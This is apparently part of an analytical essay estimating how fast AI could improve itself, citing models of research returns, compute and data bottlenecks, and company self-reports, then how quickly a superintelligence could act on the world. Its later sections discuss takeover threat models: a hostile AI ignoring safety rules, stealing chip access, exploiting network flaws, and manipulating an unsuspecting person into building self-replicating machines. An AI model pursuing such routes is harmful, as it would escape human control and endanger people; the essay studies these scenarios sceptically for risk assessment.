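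Chan and colleagues mention two ways training might get much faster. Companies can improve an existing model repeatedly through post-training, the further training that follows the long initial run, instead of starting from scratch. Better methods can also reduce the training needed to reach a given level of ability. If a three-month run became ten times more efficient, the company could finish it in nine days. Or it could still train for three months and use the whole efficiency gain to get a better model. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence about how far these workarounds can go.

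Harris's factor of a million matters much less if it speeds up research but not training. Suppose a round consists of three months of research and three months of training. If AI does the research a million times faster, that half of the round shrinks to about eight seconds, but the whole round still takes three months. Training is then a serial bottleneck, a step that more intelligence or more workers can't shorten much. The AI researchers could use their eight seconds, or the three months that follow, to look for quicker ways to train, but they would still have to test them on real chips.

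Testing can also slow the loop. An AI could propose a thousand changes to itself in an hour, but if it takes a week of experiments to learn which ones help, a useful cycle lasts a week. Some changes, such as those meant to make code run faster, are quick to check. Others may show their value only in a full-sized model.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord expects that generation time can't fall below some minimum, and that capability probably has a ceiling. Together these limits suggest an explosion in phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, rounds shorten and the growth rate itself climbs. A curve with p above 1 might fit this explosive phase well for a while. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches its ceiling. Ord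 assumes here that each round improves capability by a constant proportion, and other assumptions would change the shapes of the growth curves.

In a simple example, each round of self-improvement doubles capability, the first round takes six months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. With no floor on the length of a round, capability becomes infinite within a year. With a floor of three months, the second round already reaches it, and capability then grows sixteenfold a year, which requires only four doublings a year, compared with two at the start. With a floor of one week, the rounds reach it in a little under a year, and capability then grows about a thousandfold every ten weeks.

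An intelligence explosion could hit a ceiling at several levels. Even the best possible reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts and would fail to predict chaotic systems. Progress could stop well below that level because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or because training data may lack much of what people know but never write down. It might also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that began it. An explosion that stopped at one of these lower ceilings could produce an AI much less capable than a nearly perfect mind, though possibly still far beyond any person. Ord notes that people often imagine an explosion stopping only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then reason about what a nearly perfect mind would do.

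People could also slow self-improvement deliberately. Li and colleagues model a company that moves some of its AI researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only postpones the explosion, but moving a growing share can turn it into ordinary exponential growth. With their illustrative numbers, the company would have to move 47% of its AI researchers by the time capability was ten times today's, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times today's. Companies racing each other would find that hard to accept.

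### Measures that can mislead

All of this treats capability as a number, and Ord is wary of how people choose the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo ratings. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so whether AI progress looks faster than exponential can depend on which scale the forecaster picked.

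Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Suppose an AI fails at one task in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. The average number of tasks between failures rises tenfold each time, while the success rate goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If the AI stopped failing altogether, like a calculator that never makes an arithmetic mistake, the average number of tasks between failures would be infinite and the success rate would be 100%.

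Ord thinks a widely used measure has the same weakness. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. A model with an infinite score would do that kind of task with perfect reliability at any length, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality.

The threshold for reaching infinity depends less on the choice of measure than the curve's general shape does, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But this is of limited help, since nobody can observe an infinity in advance. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. A smooth equation with p above 1 might seem to fit, and it would predict a date for the infinity. If the growth rate instead kept rising by ten percentage points a month,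 the measure would never reach infinity, and the rate would take more than 4,000 years to become 52,560 times its starting value. Three months of data can't distinguish these two patterns, which is one reason Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### How fast growth could be with a floor

A minimum cycle length rules out infinite speed but not very high speed, and Ord's paper leaves open how high. Li and colleagues examined a version of the smooth equation in which each improvement takes three months to reach the AI workforce. The delay removes the infinity, but in the long run the logarithm of capability still doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, an AI that had already improved a hundredfold would reach a ten-thousandfold improvement about six months later, and a hundred-millionfold improvement about six months after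 that.

Harris's timescale is much harder to reach. It requires a year's progress at the present rate every ten minutes, on average, so a three-month round would have to produce about 13,000 years of such progress. Even if capability now doubles only once a year, that round would have to multiply it by a number roughly 4,000 digits long. It is hard to imagine a ceiling on capability that high. Sustaining Harris's pace therefore seems to require rounds that last minutes or hours, and the loops known to be that short look most likely to run out of improvements.

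Even if each round of self-improvement takes months, capability can still jump suddenly, because a single round can produce a large gain. A company might train a model for three months and find, on the day it switches the model on, that it is far more capable than the last one. Outsiders who didn't know about the training run would see the change happen in an afternoon. The company would have had three months to prepare, but only if it knew what was coming.

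In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. He doesn't find this very comforting, because even if AI only made research a constant ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

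## Estimating how much automated research would speed up AI

A constant tenfold speed-up, as in Ord's example, wouldn't make progress keep accelerating. That requires the returns to research effort, r, to be above 1. This measures how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total effort ever put into it doubles. More efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips, so if r is 2, one doubling of effort doubles the workforce twice. If r is 0.5, it produces only half a doubling, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

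### How researchers estimate r

AI has not yet taken over its own research completely, so estimates of r come from years when people did most of it. The usual method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In a simple case from Tadepalli, staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the computing power needed for a fixed result has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.86 and 0.92, so r is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold.

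The efficiency figure is the weakest part of this estimate. Tadepalli pools four estimates of it, one based on the falling price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions and three based on the cost of training, and gets a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. With the same growth in staff, r could be between 0.5 and 2.3.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (where AI learns by trial and error). They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. The table also includes Tadepalli's own figure and one he lists for chess programs.

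| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All but one of these ranges include 1, so on most of this evidence progress could either accelerate or fade.

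The central estimates may also be off. Chan and colleagues point out that companies were buying far more chips during the years the data cover. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when it trains with little. Some of the progress credited to better software may therefore have needed the extra chips, and r would be lower if the stock of chips stopped growing. On the other hand, correcting either of two flaws in most estimates would raise r. They leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs, although many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

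### A tenfold speed-up in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues nevertheless work out what would happen if AI took over all the research and r stayed at its historical level. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get 1.40 for how much extra researchers speed up progress and 1.01 for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the first number by the second gives an r of about 1.39.

The difference between the two quantities, 0.39, determines how quickly progress accelerates. Each time software efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as recent doublings in training efficiency have taken. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the first nine take about 17 months in total. Progress is then slightly more than ten times as fast as today.

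This result depends on the first quantity as well as r. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. If doubling them made progress only 1.5 times as fast, with r still at 1.39, the same arithmetic shows that the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

The calculation may also underestimate the speedup, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump that a sudden supply of AI researchers might cause. Chan and colleagues estimate that this supply could equal 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than present models. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day, and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a research task that takes a person up to a working day.

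Five weeks is still about 5,000 times as long as the ten minutes a year's progress would take at the pace used above for Harris's scenario. Reaching that pace on the same curve would require software efficiency to double about 40 times instead of nine, and r would have to stay high throughout. It can't stay high forever, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because software will eventually reach physical and computational limits.

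### A simulation with a limit on software

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) describes a simulation that includes both the initial jump and the limit. The simulation begins when an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company gets no more chips after that, and nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe or legal.

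The simulation then repeats a short calculation. Software doubles, the clock moves forward by the time this took, and r determines how long the next doubling will take. The value of r falls slightly after each doubling and reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

The most important inputs are the initial speed-up, the starting value of r and the distance to the limit. For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. At that median, 900 times as much thinking (30 times the researchers at 30 times the speed) would make software progress only about eight times as fast, mainly because the researchers would still share the same chips. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would become between 2 and 20 times faster, and other methods gave similar or higher figures.

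In one of the simulation's formulas, the pace of research rises with the square root of thinking speed. Harris's millionfold increase in speed would then make software progress a thousand times faster, so a year's worth would take about nine hours.

They start with an estimate of r for computer vision, which is 1.4. They double it because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because the company gets no more chips for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer get the easy gains that each new scale of hardware offers. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, on the assumption that returns will have worsened by the time AI can do all the research. Each adjustment is a judgement, and any one of them could move the result across the threshold of 1.

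Estimating how far AI training is from its efficiency limit takes even more guesswork. A human brain performs an estimated 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If an AI that can automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. The brain also falls short of the limit, because it takes in little data for its size, spends much of its time on things unrelated to AI research, and has slow connections. Davidson and Houlden conclude that training could become between a million and 10 quadrillion (10^16) times more efficient. At recent rates, that amounts to 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

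They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges, and got the following chances:

| Amount of progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, three years of progress took the field from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. All four probabilities are conditional on full automation having already happened, and the paper advises against taking more than one digit seriously.

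Ten years of progress in four months is 30 times the recent pace, so a year's worth of progress would take 12 days. The authors don't expect that pace to last a whole year without a radically new kind of AI. With every input at its median, r falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. By their equations, the pace then peaks at less than a third above the initial eightfold speed-up, so the feedback adds little to that first jump.

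At the high end of the range, where r starts at 3.6 and the other inputs stay at their medians, the same equations give software progress that is briefly more than a thousand times as fast as in recent years, before the limit stops it. So the simulation doesn't rule out a short burst on a scale of hours. Such a burst would soon use up what was left to discover, since at ten minutes for each year's worth, even 16 years of progress would take less than three hours. It would also require experiments and training to speed up just as much.

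### Computing power for experiments

The number of automated researchers can grow without any new chips, but each then has fewer chips for testing ideas. How much this slows them depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution.

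The disagreement is largely about how big a useful experiment has to be. If experiments must grow in step with the largest models, the data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and final models in the same proportion. But if researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in a large model, a company could run a great many of them on the chips it has. Researchers already make some such predictions from very small models. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled.

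According to an automated summary posted under Ho and Whitfill's essay, accounting for computing power cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1. If so, progress would jump after full automation and then gradually slow.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a stricter formula, in which unlimited thinking can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. With one plausible setting, an endless supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, so a year's worth of progress would take about 12 days.

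That ceiling is uncertain because it depends on the starting point. For a company with all of today's chips but only one slow researcher, the same formula with the same setting would also give a maximum speedup of 30 times from unlimited help. But a real company, with thousands of researchers using those chips, is probably more than 30 times faster than that one person would be. The figure of 30 is a good guide only if today's companies have about the right balance of people and chips.

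### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet, and the supply of text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Companies have partly overcome this shortage in mathematics and programming. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and the model learns from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI can change some code, run it and measure the result. It suits biology much less, because checking an answer may require a slow and noisy experiment.

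So AI could get rapidly better at AI research without improving as much at everything else. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the board. They also describe how an acceleration could stall. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and nearly all of what remains comes from the process AI hasn't improved.

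### Tasks that resist automation

However fast the AI is, research can go at most ten times faster if people still have to do a tenth of it and nothing else can make up for that tenth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for instance, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Tadepalli's model allows larger speedups, because progress on some tasks can partly make up for slowness on others. With his central setting, research could go up to about 6 times faster when people still do half of it, and up to about 370 times faster when they do a tenth. For research to keep accelerating, the human share therefore has to keep shrinking quickly. Using METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, he estimates that each doubling of that length would automate about 60% of the work people still do.

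In his model, an explosion requires AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough and to become efficient enough to supply a growing workforce for them. The returns to each must exceed 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, which suggests that it is a likelier obstacle than tasks that are hard to automate.

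This result supports the idea of an explosion, but the model measures a task's difficulty only by how long it takes a person. It assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. Yet deciding which of two research projects to abandon may take an experienced scientist five minutes and still be hard to automate. The model's 49% figure also leaves out two of the main obstacles, the computing power needed for experiments and for training.

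### Training runs of three months or more

The tenfold speed-up in 17 months leaves time for only five consecutive three-month training runs. But software efficiency has to double nine times in that period, and the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. Either each new model must bring almost two doublings, or much of the improvement must come without training a model from scratch.

Forethought tested a version of the simulation in which training time has to halve each time the pace of progress doubles. The company shortens its training runs by giving up some of its software gains. This hardly changed the results. The chance of at least three years' progress in one year was 57%, and the chance of at least ten years' progress in one year was 19%. When progress is accelerating, software typically doubles about five times before the pace doubles once, so giving up one more doubling is a small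 loss.

However, the test assumes that companies can keep shortening their training runs indefinitely. If there is a minimum generation time, the fastest bursts in the simulation can't happen.

### What the companies report about their own speed

AI companies report a rapid increase in their use of AI for their own work. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By its count, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

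None of these figures measures how much faster research would go. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their current pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Under the more generous assumptions of Tadepalli's model, it would go at most about 2.2 times as fast.

Surveys come closer to measuring speed, but they too rely on self-reports. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates warrant caution because a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues found that AI tools from early that year made experienced programmers less productive, though the tools have improved a great deal since.

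### Whether the feedback can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to check whether AI progress would now keep accelerating even if staff and chips stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7.

To derive their condition, Cunningham and colleagues follow a small improvement once around the loop. In past models, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has come with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index. They take r to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so another 1% gain in efficiency needs 1% more research effort. If a 0.065-point rise in capability is to provide that extra effort, each full point must increase research effort by about 15%.

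They compare this with the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If AI had no effect on researchers' productivity at the start of the period and quadrupled it by the end, each point added about 9%. If AI doubled productivity, the top of METR's survey range, each point added about 4%. To reach 15% a point, AI would have had to make researchers more than nine times as productive. On these numbers, AI does speed up its own development, but not enough for the feedback to sustain itself.

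The conclusion is sensitive to r. If r were 1.89, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the claimed fourfold gain would be just above it. The comparison is rough, because Cunningham and colleagues count both chips and people as research effort. The average may also hide a recent change. If AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4, the recent gain would be 19% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and don't rule out it passing the threshold soon.

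Outside measurements can't yet settle how much automated research would speed up AI. The length of task that AI can complete doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. The acceleration is real, but companies were also adding chips quickly, and Tadepalli credits software with slightly less than half of the growth. That software share combines the contributions of AI and people.

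The most useful missing number is the rate at which the leading companies' software is becoming more efficient. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion happened in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove about 45% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

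## Estimating how fast a superintelligence could act on the world

The speed of research affects how soon a superintelligence might exist. Harris also feared what it would do once it existed, and he measured the danger by how much thinking it could do in a week. How much of that thinking would lead to changes in the world depends on how fast an AI actually thinks and how often it has to wait.

### How much faster than people an AI would think

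Today's AI already runs on electronic circuits, whose speed was the basis for Harris's figure of a million, but it is nowhere near a million times faster than a person. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what AI could achieve if things go well, Dario Amodei estimates that current systems work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, because they read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, assumes the same range for what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone for weeks. Larger models tend to be slower and better chips make them faster, and so far the two effects have roughly cancelled out.

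Reading and writing speed is only a rough guide to thinking speed, but other projections are also far below a million times human speed. Forethought's simulation gave its automated researchers 30 times human speed. The much larger figures on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe what physics permits, so we can't use them to estimate how fast the first superintelligence would be.

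At 10 to 100 times human speed, an AI does between ten weeks and two years of thinking in a week, instead of 19,000 years. This strengthens Deutsch's first answer, that people could absorb or rebut the ideas of minds only five years ahead of them. An AI would need 18 days at 100 times our speed, or six months at 10 times, to do five years of thinking, which is long enough for people to read some of the results and argue with them.

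The same evidence counts against Deutsch's second answer, which depends on AIs' speed increasing gradually. Language models could write faster than any person while they were still bad at most jobs. Their ability rose gradually, but they never went through a stage of thinking at human speed. So any slower stage of the kind he described would have to come from AIs that are fast but not yet very capable.

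An AI company can also run many copies at once, and Amodei expects millions. A million copies at only 10 times human speed would do about 190,000 years of thinking in a week, almost ten times Harris's figure, but each copy would have done only ten weeks of it. Running many copies is fine for searching through a million possible drugs but much less useful for a long argument in which every step depends on the one before.

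### What waiting does to a fast thinker

The faster a mind runs, the longer everything else seems to take.

| Event | How long it seems at 100 times human speed | How long it seems at a million times |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes one minute to answer a question | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1.9 years |
| A fast-growing bacterium divides (20 minutes) | 33 hours | 38 years |
| A laboratory grows cells for a week | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |
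| A clinical trial runs for nine months | 75 years | 750,000 years |

An AI could use the wait to think about something else, but its project would still be waiting. Computer scientists describe the effect with Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors. If w is the share of a project spent on waiting that nobody can shorten, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes, then

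overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If a project lasts ten months and one of them is unavoidable waiting, even infinite intelligence could make it at most ten times faster. The same limit applies to research in which people still do a tenth of the work. Thinking 100 times faster would already make the project 9.2 times faster, and thinking a million times faster would make it almost exactly 10 times faster, so it hardly matters for a project like this whether Harris or Amodei is right about speed.

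The development of a COVID-19 vaccine shows how large the share of time spent waiting can be. The American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on their design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so an AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published.

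Most of the rest was spent making the first batches, preparing the trials and running them. In the final trial, volunteers had two injections four weeks apart, and for the main result researchers counted infections starting two weeks after the second. That schedule takes six weeks, so the whole process would have been only about eight times faster even if everything else had taken no time. Amodei, who thinks trials are too slow, suggests about two months would arguably have been enough for approval. Mass production and delivery took longer still. It took until late 2021 for half the world's people to receive a first dose of any COVID vaccine.

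Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of steps, though, and a clever planner can change the list. An AI might design a vaccine that works after one injection, or persuade regulators to accept a trial in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Much of the disagreement over how fast a superintelligence could act is about how many slow steps it could avoid.

### Changes that take minutes

A superintelligence may have very little to wait for when the machines and connections it needs already exist. On 25 January 2003, a program of only 376 bytes, known as Slammer or Sapphire, began copying itself between computers that ran Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, it would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about two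 and a half minutes, but its own traffic clogged the network and slowed it down. It still reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines, and the overload led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

Slammer spread quickly because it didn't have to wait for replies. It fitted into a single packet of data, so an infected computer could send it to one address after another as fast as its connection allowed. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to contact each computer and wait for a reply before sending itself, and the number of infected computers doubled about every 37 minutes.

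Financial markets can also change in minutes. On 6 May 2010, a large investor's program began to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price, so heavier trading made it sell faster. The contract fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in other securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their levels shortly before. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, didn't cause the crash but made it worse.

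In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused a much larger disruption. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. Windows computers that received the update in those 78 minutes crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Recovery took days, and about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, the software that had received the update, were back online by 29 July, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

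None of these incidents required intelligence. Slammer followed a few fixed instructions, the selling program ignored prices, and the CrowdStrike outage was an accident. An AI trying to do harm could presumably do more, so Harris's timescale of minutes or hours is realistic for damage done through networks.

However, each case depended on access that already existed. Slammer used a flaw that Microsoft had published a fix for six months earlier, and CrowdStrike's customers had already given it permission to change their computers. A superintelligence would first have to find such a flaw or obtain such permission, which could take much longer than using it. These events also did not give anyone control of anything important. Running millions of computers for one's own purposes while their owners try to take them back is much harder than crashing them.

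### Changes that take months or years

Actions outside computer networks take much longer. The times below are typical of how people work today, so a superintelligence could probably beat some of them.

| Change | Usual time | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading software over an existing network | Minutes to hours | Speed of connections |
| Growing cells for an experiment | Days to weeks | Cells divide at their own pace |
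| Testing a treatment on animals | Months or more | Effects take time to appear |
| Testing a treatment on people | Months to years | Effects take time to appear, and trials need many volunteers |
| Making an advanced chip in a working factory | About three months | Hundreds of steps in sequence |
| Building a new chip factory | Three years or more | Construction and specialised equipment |

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for example, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Some of that time went on hiring, negotiating and training, which better planning could shorten. But the concrete still has to set and the equipment has to arrive, and the equipment makers have to wait for their own suppliers.

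A superintelligence would act faster by using existing factories, chips and laboratories than by building new ones. Buying or stealing access to a million chips could take days, while making a million more could take months. This suggests that a superintelligence could act quickly at first, and would then slow down when it needed something that didn't exist yet.

### Amodei's case that physical limits would slow AI down

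Amodei rejects both the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows from economics the idea that adding more of one input helps less and less when another is scarce. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Likewise, more intelligence may help an AI little when something else it needs is scarce.

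The shortages he has in mind include experimental data. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a larger accelerator sooner. Chaotic systems are another limit, because small forecast errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days.

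His main forecast is for biology, where he guesses that powerful AI could make at least ten times as many major discoveries, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is open to as much as 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in a single year. These views are compatible, even though 1,000 years of progress in ten years averages 100 a year, because his doubt is mainly about delay. Some experiments have to follow others, and each takes time, so the first year might produce little however many copies of the AI were at work. Later, the results of thousands of parallel projects could arrive together.

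Amodei supports the tenfold figure by pointing out that a small number of scientists make many of the most important discoveries, often several each, which suggests that talent matters more than lucky experiments. Discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. An AI that read everything and made the connection early could have saved many of those years, even if experiments ran no faster.

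This is decent evidence that more intelligence would speed up biology, but weak evidence of how much. If scientists have overlooked one discovery like CRISPR, they may have overlooked a hundred, or only a few. Amodei calls his forecasts guesses and says they will almost certainly be wrong in detail.

A more serious problem with using Amodei's forecast to answer Harris is that it assumes an AI that obeys the law and avoids harming people, so it waits for trials and permission. Amodei says that without this assumption the discussion returns to AI's risks, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses those risks, uses the same definition of powerful AI. A hostile AI could ignore every safety rule. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and parts to arrive, but it might need far fewer of them to do damage than a drug company needs to prove that a medicine is safe.

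### Whether a superintelligence would need many experiments

Yudkowsky thinks people need so many experiments largely because they are bad at learning from the ones they have done. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. Even if he is right, it wouldn't know that general relativity was true, because many theories would fit those three frames. To choose between them, it would need a measurement for which they predict different results.

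His point is stronger for engineering, where better prediction can remove waiting that faster thinking alone can't. Suppose a new machine has ten parts, each part takes a week to test, and engineers can't start on one until the previous one works. If one design in five succeeds, they will need 50 weeks on average. An AI whose designs always worked the first time would need ten weeks. If it could also predict how the parts would fit together, it could test all ten at once and finish in a week, or even skip the tests and build the whole machine.

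AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is good evidence that AI can do this. Biologists often spent months or years working out a single shape in the laboratory, and AlphaFold can usually predict one in minutes or hours. Amodei also cites it as a proof of principle. But AlphaFold can save experiments now because it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had determined over about half a century. An AI working on a kind of machine that nobody has built would have less to learn from. It would know the relevant physics, but solving the equations exactly for large molecules takes far more computing power than anyone has.

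Yudkowsky has also suggested how an AI could avoid building factories. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes an AI that orders custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories and persuades an unsuspecting person to combine them into the first microscopic machines, which then build better ones. He meant this as a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, and expected a real one to think of something cleverer.

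Even under this plan, a laboratory has to make the molecules and a courier has to deliver them, which would take days at least. The plan also depends on the first machines working with little or no testing, and nobody has shown that they would. Nobody can rule out every faster route, because that would require anticipating ideas that people haven't had. But it seems fair to ask for some evidence that a particular route exists before treating it as likely. For molecular machines, that evidence comes mostly from living cells.

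### What self-replicating machines could do

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea of such machines famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined microscopic "assemblers" that could put molecules together piece by piece and copy themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, a single assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours.

The same arithmetic works for mass. Going from 1 kilogram of machines to a trillion kilograms takes 40 doublings, since doubling 40 times multiplies the starting mass by about 1.1 trillion. A trillion kilograms is about half the weight of the steel the world makes in a year.

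| Time for each doubling | Time from 1 kilogram to a trillion kilograms |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes, like a fast-growing bacterium | 13 hours |
| 1 hour | 40 hours |
| 1 day | 40 days |
| 1 year | 40 years |

Starting small adds little to the total time. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so growing from one bacterium to a kilogram takes 50 doublings, or 17 hours at the fastest doubling rate. The doubling time matters far more, and for ordinary factories and robots it might be closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

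Bacteria can double every 20 minutes, but they have never covered the planet because they run out of food. Drexler made the same point about his assemblers, which would use up their chemicals long before they outweighed the Earth. Energy would be a problem too. In the last of the 40 doublings, the machines would have to build half a trillion kilograms of new machines in 20 minutes. Even if each kilogram took only a million joules, about a tenth of the food energy in a kilogram of bread, they would use energy about 20 times as fast as humanity does now.

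Suppose instead that the machines run only on the sunlight falling on one square kilometre of ground, which averages about 200 million watts over day and night. If they wasted none of it, at a million joules per kilogram they could build about 240,000 kilograms of new machines every 20 minutes. The swarm would reach that limit after roughly 18 doublings, or six hours. It would then grow by the same amount every 20 minutes, and would need about 160 years to reach a trillion kilograms. To keep doubling, it would have to spread, and its growth would then depend on how fast it could travel.

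Viruses have a similar limit. The virus that causes COVID-19 copies itself inside a cell within hours, but early outbreaks took days to double because the virus could spread only when people met.

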